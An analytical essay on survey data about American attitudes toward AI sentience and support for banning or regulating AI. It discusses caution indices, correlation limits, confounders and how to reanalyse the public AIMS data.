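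The surrounding questions are a more likely cause. The main survey has many questions about how people should treat sentient AIs, while the supplement concentrates on risk and safety. Answering a question about human extinction may make people more willing to support bans than considering whether robots deserve respect. The researchers didn't assign people to the two questionnaires at random, so events between the two surveys could also have affected the answers.

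The latest figure, 69% for 2026, comes from a main wave, and the comparable figure for 2023 is 61.5%. The 2023 supplement's figure is almost exactly the same as the 2026 one, so comparing those two could wrongly suggest that nothing has changed in three years.

### Why people might want to ban sentient AI

The statement about sentient AI proposes a global ban without giving a reason. Some people may agree because they want to protect humans from machines with desires of their own. Others may want to spare the machines suffering, which is Metzinger's reason. Still others may feel that making minds is wrong, even if the machines would be happy and nobody would get hurt.

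Sentience Institute suggests that people may support the ban because they see sentience as belonging to humans and want to keep it that way, or because they just prefer the world to stay as it is. Their support could also reflect a general distrust of advanced AI, in which case the word "sentience" may hardly affect their answers.

The best evidence about these motives comes from the 2021 wave, which asked respondents to imagine a future where sentient AIs are widespread. Pauketat and colleagues found that people who scored higher on the caution index expected AI welfare to be a less important social issue in that future and expected less need to advocate for AI rights. This counts against the idea that most people support the bans to spare AIs suffering.

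The result about advocacy is the more convincing of the two. Someone who cares about AIs might give their welfare a low score for importance because they expect society to ignore it. But that person should also think that advocacy is badly needed, and cautious people tended to think the opposite. Caution was also largely unrelated to whether respondents expected people to treat AIs cruelly or exploit them. If respondents wanted the bans out of concern for AIs, those who expected more cruelty should have been more cautious.

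In the main 2023 wave, 61.5% supported a ban on developing sentient AI, but only 47.9% supported a ban on making sentient AIs work without their consent. If roughly the same people had opinions on both, more than a fifth of the first ban's supporters (at least 13.6 of the 61.5 points) did not support the second. It would be odd to want to prevent sentient machines out of concern for their suffering but not object to forced labour. However, as Pauketat and colleagues point out, some people may have thought that "consent" makes no sense for a machine. In the supplement, people who were more cautious also tended to be less concerned about how AIs are treated.

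Sympathy for AI could still be the main motive for a minority of supporters. If one supporter in ten wanted the ban for the sake of the machines, the other nine would determine the correlation. This minority matters here because people who think AI can already suffer are the most likely to have this motive.

The evidence fits fear better than moral objection as a reason for supporting the ban on sentient AI. In 2021 and 2023, people who felt more threatened by AI were also more cautious, and the questionnaire that focused on risk produced more support for the ban. But someone who thinks creating minds is wrong may also find those minds threatening, so these results can't separate the two motives. Researchers could ask supporters whether they would still want the ban if sentient AIs were certain to be harmless to humans, and then if they were certain to be happy. A person who says yes both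 times probably objects to creating sentient AIs at all.

### The caution index

Several of these findings use the caution index, which is a poor measure of support for restricting AI. Two-thirds of the score comes from support for bans on "AI-enhanced humans" and "robot-human hybrids", which depends on what people think about altering humans.

As a result, the index can wrongly rank someone who opposes a ban on sentient AI as more cautious than someone who supports it. On the seven-point scale, a person who strongly supports both bans on altered humans (7 and 7) but opposes the ban on sentient AI (2) scores 5.3. A person who strongly supports the ban on sentient AI (7) but mildly opposes the other two (3 and 3) scores 4.3.

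AIMS doesn't define "hybrids" or "enhanced humans", so it isn't clear what people have in mind when they answer the questions about banning them. Sentience Institute notes that the terms could cover hearing aids and prosthetic limbs that use AI, but presumes that most people imagine something more futuristic, such as a cyborg from a film. Many Americans dislike the idea of merging people with machines. In the supplement, 59% opposed uploading human minds to computers, and the bans on hybrids and enhanced humans were both slightly more popular than the ban on sentient AI. The index may therefore measure unease about merging people with machines as much as caution about AI.

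In 2021, Pauketat and colleagues called their index of support for three bans "AS Caution", for caution about artificial sentience. In the 2023 supplement they renamed it "AI Caution", although the three bans were the same. The new name suggests a view about AI development in general, but the index includes nothing about slowing AI, regulating it or limiting how powerful it becomes.

The finding that people who saw more mind in language models were less cautious could mean that they were more relaxed about cyborgs, rather than less willing to slow AI down. Someone who thinks machines can have minds may see less of a boundary between humans and machines, and so have less reason to object to mixing the two, but could still want much stricter regulation of AI companies.

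Agreement bias affects the index as well, because all three statements begin with "I support a global ban" and none is reversed. People who agree with everything get high scores for both caution and perceived threat, since all three threat statements say that AI may be harmful. Part of the correlation between threat and caution may come from this tendency to agree.

Because the AIMS data are public, researchers can avoid the problem with altered humans by analysing the sentience ban separately. But a single answer is noisier than an average of three, and noise tends to weaken correlations, so a small link between belief and the ban would be harder to detect. The supplement allows a better measure of support for slowing AI: the average of the two regulation statements, with scores on the second reversed.

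## Whether believers back restriction more often

Sentience Institute's reports on the 2021 and 2023 surveys do not compare support for restriction between people who think AI is sentient and people who don't. The closest result gives some reason to doubt that believers support restriction more. In the 2023 supplement, people who saw more mind in language models were less cautious about AI and felt less threatened by it. But perceived mind was measured as an average of 14 capacities, so people who think AI is sentient could still support restriction more than others do.

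### Two clusters of attitudes

Pauketat and colleagues correlated the supplement's main indices and found two clusters. The first contains three measures of worry, which are the caution index, perceived threat, and the perceived risk that AI will cause human extinction or escape human control. People who scored high on one of these tended to score high on the other two. The second cluster contains mind perception, trust in AI, positive emotions towards it (such as awe and compassion), concern for how people treat AIs, and concern for language models that might one day suffer. People who scored high on measures in the first cluster tended to score low on those in the second.

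Some attitudes don't fit this pattern. Agreement that AIs should be subservient to humans had no clear relationship with either cluster. People who thought that reality matches science fiction saw slightly more risk in AI, but they also trusted it more and felt more positive about it.

The clusters describe tendencies, and many people fit both. In the supplement, 69.5% supported the ban on sentient AI, and 67.9% agreed that if a language model develops the capacity to suffer, we must avoid causing it unnecessary suffering. If roughly the same people had opinions on both statements, at least 37% agreed with both (69.5 + 67.9 − 100).

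Agreement bias can't explain why the two clusters are negatively correlated. People who agree with every statement score high on caution and threat, but also on trust (e.g. "I trust chatbots") and treatment (e.g. "Robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect"), which makes the correlations between the clusters more positive. The real opposition between caution and trust is therefore probably a bit stronger than the survey shows.

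It is harder to judge how much these links matter, because Pauketat and colleagues mostly discuss their direction, not their strength. With the supplement's effective sample of 1,082 people, chance alone can easily produce correlations of up to about 0.06 in either direction. A correlation of 0.04, which is "small" on the scale based on preregistered studies, would therefore be indistinguishable from no link.

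Even a much stronger correlation would leave most of the variation in people's caution unexplained. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. If mind perception and caution correlated at -0.16, which is "medium" on the same scale, they would share less than 3% of their variation. At -0.3, which is medium by the traditional rule of thumb, they would share 9%.

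### Why 2021 looked different

The negative link between caution and concern for AIs did not appear in the first wave, in 2021, when Pauketat and colleagues found no correlation between caution and moral consideration. Their measures of moral consideration include a four-item mind perception index, which suggests that seeing more mind in AI also had little to do with caution that year. The finding that people who see more mind are less cautious therefore depends on the supplement.

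A change in wording may explain part of the difference. Most of the 2021 questions about how to treat AIs specified that the AIs were sentient, and the supplement dropped that word. According to Anthis and colleagues, 71% of people in the main 2023 wave agreed that sentient AIs deserve to be treated with respect, while 56% of people in the supplement said the same of AIs in general.

Someone who wants to ban sentient AI may agree that a machine with feelings would deserve respect, but think that today's chatbots feel nothing and that it is silly to worry about being rude to ChatGPT. This person would score high on both caution and moral consideration on the 2021 questions, but high on caution and low on concern on the 2023 questions. If many cautious people think this way, their disbelief that today's chatbots have feelings would turn the correlation negative, as it did. But the supplement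 also took place after ChatGPT's release and asked much more about risk, and either difference could have changed the correlation too.

Sentience Institute overstated how consistent the pattern was when it wrote, in its report on the supplement, that each wave of AIMS suggests a link between more caution and less moral consideration. In 2021, the only support came from two questions about an imagined future, on the importance of AI welfare and the need for advocacy. In the main 2023 wave, it came from comparing national averages with those from 2021. Perceived threat had risen, and several measures of moral consideration had fallen by amounts that chance could explain. The averages could have moved this way without any individual becoming both more worried and less caring.

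One other question from 2021 came a little closer to measuring belief. Respondents rated the statement "Most people who are important to me think that robots/AIs cannot have feelings." Those who agreed more strongly were more cautious, after Pauketat and colleagues adjusted for demographic traits and other attitudes. Because people often share the views of their friends and family, this hints that disbelievers are the more cautious group. But the same people also showed more moral concern for AIs, which would be unexpected if they were disbelievers, and the researchers call the results ambiguous. Agreement bias could also produce the link with caution, since agreeing with statements raises a person's score on both measures.

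### From seeing a mind to believing in sentience

Believers in AI sentience very likely see more mind in AI than other people do. This doesn't show that believers are less cautious about AI, even if people who see more mind in it are less cautious. When one attitude correlates with a second, and the second with a third, the first and third need not correlate unless those correlations are very strong.

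Suppose, with invented numbers, that belief in sentience correlates with mind perception at 0.4, and mind perception correlates with support for a ban at -0.2. The correlation between belief and support must then lie within a range centred on the product of these two correlations, 0.4 × (-0.2) = -0.08. The range extends √((1 − 0.4²)(1 − 0.2²)) = 0.90 on either side, so almost any correlation is possible, from -0.98 to 0.82.

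The sign of the unknown correlation is certain only when the squares of the two known correlations add up to more than 1. Correlations of 0.8 and -0.7 would be enough (0.64 + 0.49 = 1.13), but different attitudes in a survey are rarely that closely related.

The mind perception index is also a poor guide to belief in AI sentience because only two of its 14 ratings are about feelings. Anthis and colleagues report that language models scored lowest on these two, averaging 31.9 out of 100 for having feelings and 32.7 for experiencing emotions.

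### How to make the missing comparison

Anyone can compare believers with disbelievers using the institute's public data. The 2023 supplement is the best place to start, because the same 1,099 people answered the questions about sentience, the ban and slowing AI down. An analyst would need to take these steps:

1. Download the answers from Mendeley Data, a public archive, and take the weights from the institute's analysis code on the Open Science Framework.
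2. Divide the respondents into believers, disbelievers and unsure people by their answer to the question on existing AIs (item F1 in the data).
3. Within each group, add up the weights of the people who support the sentience ban (item PMC1), those who oppose it and those with no opinion, and divide each sum by the group's total weight.
4. Do the same for the pace of AI development (AID5), the ban on AI smarter than humans (RS7) and the two opposite statements on regulation that slows AI down (RS5 and RS6).
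5. Subtract the disbelievers' percentages from the believers', and calculate a margin of error for each difference.

If a group had three members with weights of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.9, and the first two supported the ban, weighted support would be 2.1 / 3.0 = 70%, compared with 67% unweighted.

The supplement alone could reveal only a large difference in ban support between believers and disbelievers. Belief in current sentience was about as common there as in the main waves, so it had about 200 believers and perhaps 460 disbelievers. With groups of that size, the true gap would have to be at least about 11 points for the survey to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Pooling the five main waves would lower that minimum to about five points. Analysts should calculate the gap within each wave and then average the results, so that changes in national opinion between waves aren't mistaken for differences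 between believers and disbelievers.

Of the policies in steps 3 and 4, the main waves cover only the sentience ban, so testing the others would still require the supplement. The supplement also allows two more tests. The first compares the roughly 10% of respondents who think ChatGPT is sentient with everyone else, though that group has only about 110 people. The second correlates the ratings for feelings and emotions with each policy separately, instead of using the whole index. This second test includes all respondents, even the unsure ones, so it could detect a weaker link than a comparison of groups could.

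### A worked example

The 2026 figures, 17% believers and 69% support for the ban, show what such a comparison could find.

The correlation between two yes-or-no answers depends on how many people say yes to both. If belief and support for the ban were unrelated, the expected share of people with both would be 0.17 × 0.69 = 0.117. The correlation is the actual share minus this expected share, with that difference divided by √(0.17 × 0.83 × 0.69 × 0.31) = 0.174 to put it on the usual scale.

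Suppose that 60% of believers support the ban. (This number is invented, like all the figures for believers in the table below.) Then 0.60 × 0.17 = 0.102 of the population are believers who support the ban, and the correlation is (0.102 − 0.117) / 0.174, or about −0.09. The remaining supporters, 0.588 of the population, are among the 83% who are not believers, so support in that group is 0.588 / 0.83 = 71%.

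| Support among believers (invented) | Support among everyone else | Gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63% | +37 points | 0.30 |
| 80% | 67% | +13 points | 0.11 |
| 69% | 69% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 71% | −11 points | −0.09 |
| 40% | 75% | −35 points | −0.28 |
| 0% | 83% | −83 points | −0.68 |

The correlation between belief and support for the ban can't go above about 0.30, because believers are too few to account for most of the support. That is a medium correlation by the traditional rule of thumb, and reaching it would require every believer to back the ban. The correlation could go as low as -0.68. Percentages are easier to interpret. A correlation of 0.1 might seem small, but it would mean that believers were about 12 points more likely to support the ban, which is wider than the gap between many political groups.

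A single wave could easily miss a smaller gap. With 1,344 respondents, the margin of error on the gap is about ±7 points, and the true gap has to be a little over nine points to have an 80% chance of being statistically significant. If believers were five points more likely to support the ban, the survey would miss the difference about two times in three. Finding "no significant difference" in a single wave would therefore be weak evidence that belief doesn't matter.

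The example also doesn't account for who is counted in each figure. The 17% is a share of all respondents, while the 69% probably leaves out those with no opinion on the ban. If 15% had no opinion, supporters made up 59% of all respondents (0.69 × 0.85).

How "no opinion" answers are counted can reverse the result. If the invented 60% is instead the level of support among all believers, including those with no opinion, support among everyone else is (0.587 − 0.102) / 0.83 = 58%. Believers are then two points ahead of other people instead of 11 points behind, and the highest possible correlation rises from 0.30 to 0.38. An analyst who combined a figure for all believers with the published 69% would report a negative link that didn't exist. The only safe method is to calculate both groups' figures from the individual answers, using the same rule for "no opinion" in each.

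### AI researchers and the public

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. It asked how likely it was that AI systems had subjective experience, or consciousness, and what governments and developers should do about such systems. The public sample came from Prolific, and the researchers had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal.

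The public and the researchers had similar beliefs about subjective experience in AI. The median estimate of the probability that AI already had it was 5% among the public and 1% among the researchers. For 2100, the medians were 60% and 70%. The two groups did not differ significantly in when they expected it to arrive.

Their views on policy were far apart. The scores below are averages on a scale from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

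| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Governments should ban it | −0.13 | −0.91 |
| Governments should discourage it | 0.30 | −0.53 |
| Developers should never build it | 0.20 | −0.70 |
| Governments should regulate it now | 0.81 | −0.10 |
| It would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI | 0.76 | 0.29 |

Differences in belief can hardly explain gaps this large, since the two groups barely differed in what they believed. If anything, the public was more sceptical, yet it wanted more restriction. The average member of the public saw a 37% chance that AI will *never* have subjective experience, compared with 29% for the average researcher. Researchers also have another reason to oppose a ban, since it could stop their work. Only 6% of the researchers who received the invitation took part, so those who did may not be typical.

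But the paper mainly compares researchers with the public, not people with different beliefs within each group. This comparison has the same weakness as a comparison of national averages. Members of the public who thought AI was already conscious could have been much more or much less keen on a ban than the rest of the public.

The team plans to release the data when a journal publishes the paper, but the survey is too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about 18 points between believers and others. In an early question, 18% of the public said AI systems were already more likely than not to have subjective experience, close to the share of believers in AIMS. But each person saw only half of the 14 statements about policy and risk, so only about 65 of these believers would have given an opinion on the ban.

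Answers to the same question suggest that far fewer people may believe AI is sentient than AIMS found. When the team described the capacity as "pleasure and happiness" or "pain and suffering", only 6% of the public thought AI was more likely than not to have it already, and 47% thought it never would. That description is close to the AIMS definition of sentience, yet 17% to 19% of AIMS respondents said that a sentient AI exists. Part of the difference probably comes from the sample, because belief was also less common among Prolific members who answered the AIMS questions (11%). The rest may come from the format, because AIMS respondents answered yes, no or not sure when asked whether any such AI exists, while respondents here picked the earliest year in which AI would be more likely than not to have the capacity.

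Support for a ban was also far lower than in AIMS. Among the public, 31% agreed that governments should ban AI with subjective experience and 41% disagreed. Much of the rest chose the neutral option, which AIMS doesn't offer. Among those who took a side, support was 31 / (31 + 41) = 43%, still well below the 57% of Prolific members in AIMS who supported the sentience ban. "Sentience" may sound more threatening than "subjective experience", perhaps because of its use in films. A link between belief and support for a ban on "sentience" might not appear for a ban on "subjective experience", even if philosophers would treat the two proposals as nearly the same.

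Among the public, 59% agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, and 14% disagreed. This could explain support for banning such systems, but it doesn't show that the support comes from people who think AI is already sentient. Someone who is sure that today's AI feels nothing may support a ban to keep it that way.

### When people are told to assume that an AI is conscious

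The survey also included an experiment that asked all participants to imagine working at a technology company ten years from now and having come to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience. They then said whether they supported the project. One group received no further information, a second read that the company had no safeguards to make negative or painful experiences less likely for the AI, and a third read that it had such safeguards.

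| What members of the public read | Support the project | Oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about safeguards | 42% | 34% |
| No safeguards against painful experiences | 21% | 60% |
| Safeguards in place | 48% | 30% |

All three groups imagined a conscious model. Even so, in the group that read nothing about safeguards, more people supported the project than opposed it. Because no group imagined a model that felt nothing, the experiment can't show whether support would have been higher for one.

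The second row is some of the best evidence that sympathy can lead people to oppose AI. Opposition rose by 26 points when participants read that nothing protected the model from painful experiences. AIMS found little sign of sympathy among people who support the bans, but most of them don't believe that any existing AI can suffer. For people who do believe this, concern for the machine may be a much stronger motive. Believers might therefore support some restrictions more than other people do, despite the negative correlations in the 2023 supplement.

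Alternatively, participants may have thought that a company with "no safeguards" sounded careless and worried about what else it was neglecting, including their own safety. The team points out that its findings can't separate concern for humans from concern for AI systems. A cleaner test would hold the danger to humans constant, for example by telling all participants that the model was securely contained, and vary only whether it might suffer.

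If sympathy explains the result, believers may support rules on how companies treat AI rather than a ban on building it. Support was about the same with safeguards as when the team didn't mention them, so people seem to have objected to the lack of protection rather than to the existence of a conscious AI. An analyst using the AIMS data should therefore look at support for AI welfare standards as well as for bans. If believers strongly favoured the standards but supported the bans no more than others did, that would fit this experiment well.

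### Evidence from outside the United States

Nearly all of these respondents live in the United States. Some of the AI researchers were in China and Israel, but the team compared researchers with the American public, not countries with each other.

There is some evidence from other countries on each half of the question. Bullock and colleagues cite research from Singapore that links acceptance of autonomous AI systems to perceived risk and to trust in the government to regulate them. This resembles the American finding that people who see more risk in AI want more restriction. On belief, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* mentions studies suggesting that people in countries such as China and Japan attribute more mind to robots than people in countries such as the United States, Germany and Italy.

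If belief in AI sentience is more common in another country than in the United States, the correlations between belief and support for a ban won't be directly comparable. If half of a country's population were believers and 69% supported the ban, the correlation could be as high as 0.67, compared with at most 0.30 at the American level of belief. A higher correlation might reflect only the larger share of believers. Researchers comparing countries should use the percentage-point gap in support between believers and everyone else.

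## Age, AI use, religion and technology anxiety as other explanations

In the 2023 AIMS data, 25.6% of younger adults thought that some existing AI was sentient, compared with 10.7% of people aged 55 and over. If older people are also more likely to support bans on AI, then age is a confounder, and believers will support bans less than other people do even if the belief has no effect on policy views.

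A trait can create a link between belief in AI sentience and support for restricting AI only if it is related to both. CBS News found that Americans were concerned about AI taking jobs, which may well lead people to support restriction. But this worry can't explain the link unless people who have it are also more likely, or less likely, to think that AI is sentient. A trait raises the correlation if it makes people more likely to hold both attitudes, and lowers it if it makes one more likely and the other less likely, as age may do.

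### How to adjust for a trait

A partial correlation estimates how closely two attitudes would be related among people who are alike on a third trait:

partial correlation = (*L* − *B* × *S*) / √((1 − *B*²)(1 − *S*²))

Here *L* is the raw correlation between belief and support, *B* is the trait's correlation with belief, and *S* is its correlation with support. If the trait were the only connection between belief and support, their correlation would be *B* × *S*.

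Suppose, with invented numbers, that belief and caution correlate at -0.10, and that age correlates at -0.20 with belief and +0.20 with caution. Age alone would produce a correlation of -0.20 × 0.20 = -0.04 between belief and caution. The partial correlation, controlling for age, is (-0.10 + 0.04) / 0.96, or about -0.06. In this example, age explains more than a third of the link and leaves the rest unexplained.

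The invented -0.20 for belief is close to the real figure: in a sample split equally between the two age groups above, being 55 or over would correlate with belief at -0.19. The +0.20 for caution is more of a guess. For the sentience ban, it would mean that support was 18 or 19 points higher in the older group.

The formula multiplies the two correlations, so a trait weakly related to both attitudes has very little effect on the link between them. To produce a correlation of -0.16 by itself, a trait would have to correlate at about 0.4 with one attitude and -0.4 with the other. Few demographic traits correlate that strongly with opinions about AI.

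Several weak traits can still add up. An analyst can't simply subtract one product for age and another for AI use, though, because young people tend to use AI more and the two effects overlap. Multiple regression deals with this by estimating all the effects together:

support = *a* + *b* × belief + *c* × age + *d* × AI use

If support is coded as 1 for people who back a ban and 0 for everyone else, *b* is the difference in support between people who believe AI is sentient and people of the same age who use AI equally often but don't believe it is sentient. A *b* of -0.05 would mean that believers were five percentage points less likely to support the ban.

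### What the AIMS regressions tested

The AIMS team has run regressions on the 2021 wave and the 2023 supplement, but their purpose was to find out which traits predict each attitude. In the supplement, Pauketat and colleagues found that the most consistent predictors were age, gender, political orientation, being religious, and exposure to stories and information about AI, each of which predicted at least five of the eight indices.

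Only three of the eight indices measure worry about AI, so a trait could predict the other five without being related to caution, and it would not be a confounder here. The regressions also don't include the two attitudes that matter most for this comparison as separate outcomes. They use indices and numerical forecasts, which leaves out the yes-or-no question about whether sentient AI exists, and support for the sentience ban makes up only a third of the caution index.

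The regression tables give unstandardised coefficients, which depend on the units of each question, so readers can't directly compare the coefficients for caution and mind perception to see which attitude age affects more. If a regression measured age in years, a coefficient of 0.01 would mean that a 60-year-old scored 0.4 points higher than an otherwise similar 20-year-old. That difference would be noticeable on the caution index, which runs from 1 to 7, but trivial on the mind perception index, which runs from 0 to 100.

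Pauketat and colleagues did not preregister the supplement's regressions. Testing many traits against many indices will produce some false positives. If 20 traits had no real effect on any of eight indices, about eight of the 160 tests would still be significant at the usual 5% level. The team applied a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among significant results, and marked the results that failed it. But no correction can account for choices that analysts make after seeing the data, such as which traits to include or how to group the answers.

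A trait predicted five indices instead of one, which is some reassurance that the finding isn't due to chance, but less than it seems, because people's scores on the indices are correlated. People who trust AI also tend to feel positive about it, so a trait that predicts trust by chance will often predict positive emotions too.

Age, gender and exposure were also consistent predictors in the 2021 wave, which is better evidence because it surveyed different people. Pauketat and colleagues found that religiosity and political orientation predicted only some outcomes that year.

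A vegan diet was one of the strongest predictors of moral consideration for AI in 2021. People who care a lot about animal suffering may be quicker to believe that a machine has feelings, and may want to ban sentient AI for its own sake. This would raise the correlation between believing AI is sentient and supporting restrictions on it. But vegans are too small a share of Americans to have much effect on a national correlation.

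### Age

Many people would expect older Americans to be the warier group, but recent polls don't support this. In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, people under 30 expressed more concern than people aged 60 or older, according to Fortune's report. A month later, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) showed majorities in favour of more regulation across generations. (Navigator is a progressive polling project.)

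If younger people are still more likely to think AI is sentient, and are now also more likely to want restriction, age would raise support for restriction among believers relative to other people. This is the opposite of its effect in the earlier example. The table shows how large the effect could be, using the real 2023 figures for belief, invented figures for support, and equal numbers of younger and older people. Within each age group, believers and other people support the ban equally often.

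| Support among younger people | Support among older people | Support among believers | Support among everyone else | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 64% | 68% | −4 points |
| 75% | 60% | 71% | 67% | +4 points |

Age creates a gap of only four points in either case, although the age groups differ by 15 points on both belief and support. If believers were 15 points less likely to support a ban, age could explain only a small part of that gap.

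But if the age pattern did reverse between two waves, the gap between believers and everyone else could move by eight points even if belief had no effect on support. Analysts comparing the gap over time should therefore adjust for age separately in each wave, because a single adjustment for all five waves would assume that age was related to support in the same way in 2021 as in 2026.

It's too early to say that the age pattern has reversed for bans on sentient AI. The AP-NORC poll was about AI in general, and young people may be worried about things that have little to do with AI sentience, such as finding a first job. The AIMS data can show whether the pattern has reversed, because each wave records respondents' ages and their answers on the sentience ban.

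Age has a big advantage over most of the other traits as a control variable, because opinions about AI can't change how old someone is. If age and belief are related, belief can't be the cause.

### AI use and stories about AI

Exposure to AI was among the strongest predictors in 2021. Pauketat and colleagues found that it predicted five of six moral consideration indices and seven of nine forecasts about sentient AI. The six indices include both caution and mind perception, so exposure must have predicted at least one of them. It could confound the link between the two only if it predicted both.

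Owning an AI or robotic device, by contrast, did not significantly predict moral consideration or the forecasts. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that stories and information about AI may therefore shape opinion more than owning a device does.

This is plausible, but the exposure index combines stories with device use. It averages two questions, one about how often people read or watch material about AI and one about how often they interact with devices that respond to them and can choose their own behaviour. Someone who talks to a voice assistant all day but never reads about AI could score the same as someone who reads science fiction every night but owns no such device. Entering the two questions into the regression separately would show which one matters.

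We also can't infer much about chatbot users from the result for device owners, because an AI device at home in 2021 might have been a robotic vacuum cleaner. Someone who discusses their problems with a chatbot every evening has much more reason to wonder whether it has feelings.

Evidence is mixed on whether using AI makes people more likely to think it is sentient. Colombatto and Fleming found that more frequent ChatGPT users attributed more consciousness to it. But the 2024 comparison sample from Prolific had more experience with AI than the main AIMS sample and contained fewer believers in AI sentience. According to Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024*, the researchers used Prolific's "Representative Sample" option, which sets quotas for age, sex, race or ethnicity, and political affiliation. Large differences in those traits are therefore unlikely to explain the gap in belief, though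 other differences between the samples might.

Both results could be right. Frequent users may find it easier to imagine that a chatbot has a small degree of consciousness, which would raise their rating on a scale. They also see it make silly mistakes and forget what they told it, which may make them less likely to answer "yes" when asked simply whether it is sentient.

How AI use affects the correlation between belief in AI sentience and support for restrictions depends on which pattern is stronger. Use lowers the correlation if people who use AI a lot are more likely to think it is sentient and less likely to want bans, but raises it if they are less likely to do either, as the Prolific sample was.

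In 2026 polls, people who used AI often still wanted it regulated. Navigator Research found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less, and that support was strong even among the heaviest users and the people who liked AI most. In a Johns Hopkins poll, people who used AI every day also wanted regulation.

These results don't rule out AI use as a confounder, because a large majority of heavy users could support regulation and still be less likely to support it than other people. If 60% of daily users and 75% of everyone else wanted more regulation, the 15-point gap would be as large as the age gap in the table above. An analyst needs the difference in support between users and other people, which headlines about majorities don't report.

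#### When adjusting makes things worse

Unlike age, AI use can result from the attitudes being studied. Someone who thinks a chatbot has feelings may talk to it more, and someone who wants AI banned may refuse to use it. If both attitudes influence AI use, then AI use is what statisticians call a collider, and adjusting for it can make the two attitudes appear linked when they aren't.

Suppose that belief in AI sentience and support for a ban are unrelated, but that belief makes people use AI more (a correlation of +0.2) and support for a ban makes them use it less (-0.2). The partial correlation between belief and support, controlling for AI use, is then (0 + 0.04) / 0.96, or about +0.04. Among people who use AI equally often, those who think it is sentient would appear slightly more likely to support a ban.

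Looking only at daily users creates a correlation between supporting a ban and believing that chatbots have feelings, even though the two attitudes are unrelated in the population as a whole. People who support a ban but still use AI every day probably have some special reason for using it, and for some of them the reason may be that they see the chatbot as a companion with feelings.

The formula gives the same answer whether AI use influences the attitudes or the attitudes influence AI use, so the analyst can't use it to decide whether to adjust for AI use. The safest approach is to report the link with and without the adjustment. If both results have the same sign and are of similar size, it doesn't matter much which is right. Asking the same people about their AI use and attitudes several times would help more, but AIMS recruits new people for every wave.

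Enjoying science fiction is less likely to result from someone's opinions about chatbots, because many fans liked the genre long before chatbots became popular. In the supplement, Pauketat and colleagues found that people who identified more strongly as science fiction fans had more trust in AI, more positive emotions towards it and more concern for how AIs are treated. The researchers speculate that stories about murderous robots may contribute to fear of AI, but fans may also know many stories with likeable robots, or people who already like technology may be drawn to the genre. If fans also see more mind in AI and are less cautious about it, their responses would lower the correlation between belief in AI sentience and support for restricting AI.

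### Gender and politics

Gender was a consistent predictor in 2021 and in the supplement, but it probably has very little effect on the link between belief in AI sentience and support for restricting AI. Suppose women were ten percentage points more likely than men to support the sentience ban and five points less likely to think AI is sentient. Gender would then produce a correlation of less than 0.01 between belief and opposition to the ban, which is too small for a survey of this size to detect.

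Politics is harder to adjust for because its relationship with support for restriction depends on the policy. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. The parties differed more on environmental harm, competition with other countries and the pace of AI development. Politics could therefore be a confounder in questions about slowing AI down but have almost no effect in questions about human control.

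Support for regulation may not rise or fall steadily from left to right either. In Navigator's poll, 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation, but only 56% of independents did. A regression that treats politics as a single scale, with independents in the middle, would predict about 68% for them. Treating the three groups as separate categories avoids this error.

Partisan patterns can also change quickly. Because of competition with China, President Trump has opposed slowing AI down, and some people may now answer questions about the pace of AI partly according to what they think of him. Fortune reports that 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. A 2023 regression coefficient for political orientation could therefore be badly out of date, even if it was accurate at the time.

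### Religion and beliefs about spirits

Religion could affect the link in at least three ways:

- **Souls.** Someone may believe that only God can give a being a soul, and that nothing without a soul can feel. This person will say that AI is not sentient.
- **The wrongness of making minds.** Someone may think that creating minds is for God alone. This person has a strong reason to support a ban on sentient AI, whatever they think about existing systems.
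- **Spirits in objects.** Someone may believe that objects, including machines, can have spirits. This person may find it easier to accept that an AI has feelings.

A person who believes both that only God gives souls and that making minds is wrong will tend to reject AI sentience and support the ban. If many religious people think this way, religion will lower the correlation between belief in AI sentience and support for the ban. Belief in spirits could raise or lower it, because someone who sees a spirit in a machine might welcome it or fear it.

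AIMS offers direct evidence only about belief in spirits. The 2021 questionnaire measured "techno-animism", the belief that artificial things can have spirits, with two statements. One was that artificial beings have a spirit in them, and the other was that their spirits can interact with those of humans and of things in nature. Pauketat and colleagues adapted the idea from research on Japan. They found that people who agreed more with these statements showed more moral consideration for AIs. Techno-animism predicted moral consideration more strongly and consistently than the general tendency to see human qualities in machines.

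Neither the 2021 questionnaire nor the supplement included a question on whether only God can give souls or whether it is wrong to create minds. AIMS recorded whether people were religious, but that information can't show which religious beliefs are responsible for a result.

It could even make religion look irrelevant when it matters a lot, for example if half of religious people believed that only God gives souls and the other half believed that objects can have spirits.

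| Group | Think AI is sentient | Support the sentience ban |
|---|---|---|
| Religious, only God gives souls | 5% | 80% |
| Religious, objects can have spirits | 30% | 60% |
| Not religious | 17.5% | 70% |

On average, 17.5% of religious people think AI is sentient and 70% support the ban, the same percentages as among people who are not religious. In a regression, being religious would therefore predict neither attitude. Yet among religious people, 63% of those who believe AI is sentient support the ban, compared with 72% of the rest. Religious beliefs alone create this nine-point gap, but adjusting for whether people are religious would not remove it.

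The results for religiosity, which were weaker in 2021 and more consistent in the supplement, therefore leave open how much religion matters and whether it creates the link between mind perception and caution. Researchers could find out by adding a few statements to the survey, such as "Only God can give a being a soul" and "It is wrong for humans to create new minds", and adjusting for the answers separately.

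Analysts should not adjust for some of the psychological questions in the 2021 survey. Pauketat and colleagues measured people's tendency to see human qualities in machines by asking, among other things, to what extent the average robot has consciousness and the average digital simulation has emotions. Someone who thinks AI is sentient will give high answers. Comparing only people with the same answers would therefore remove most of the difference between believers and disbelievers that the analyst wants to study.

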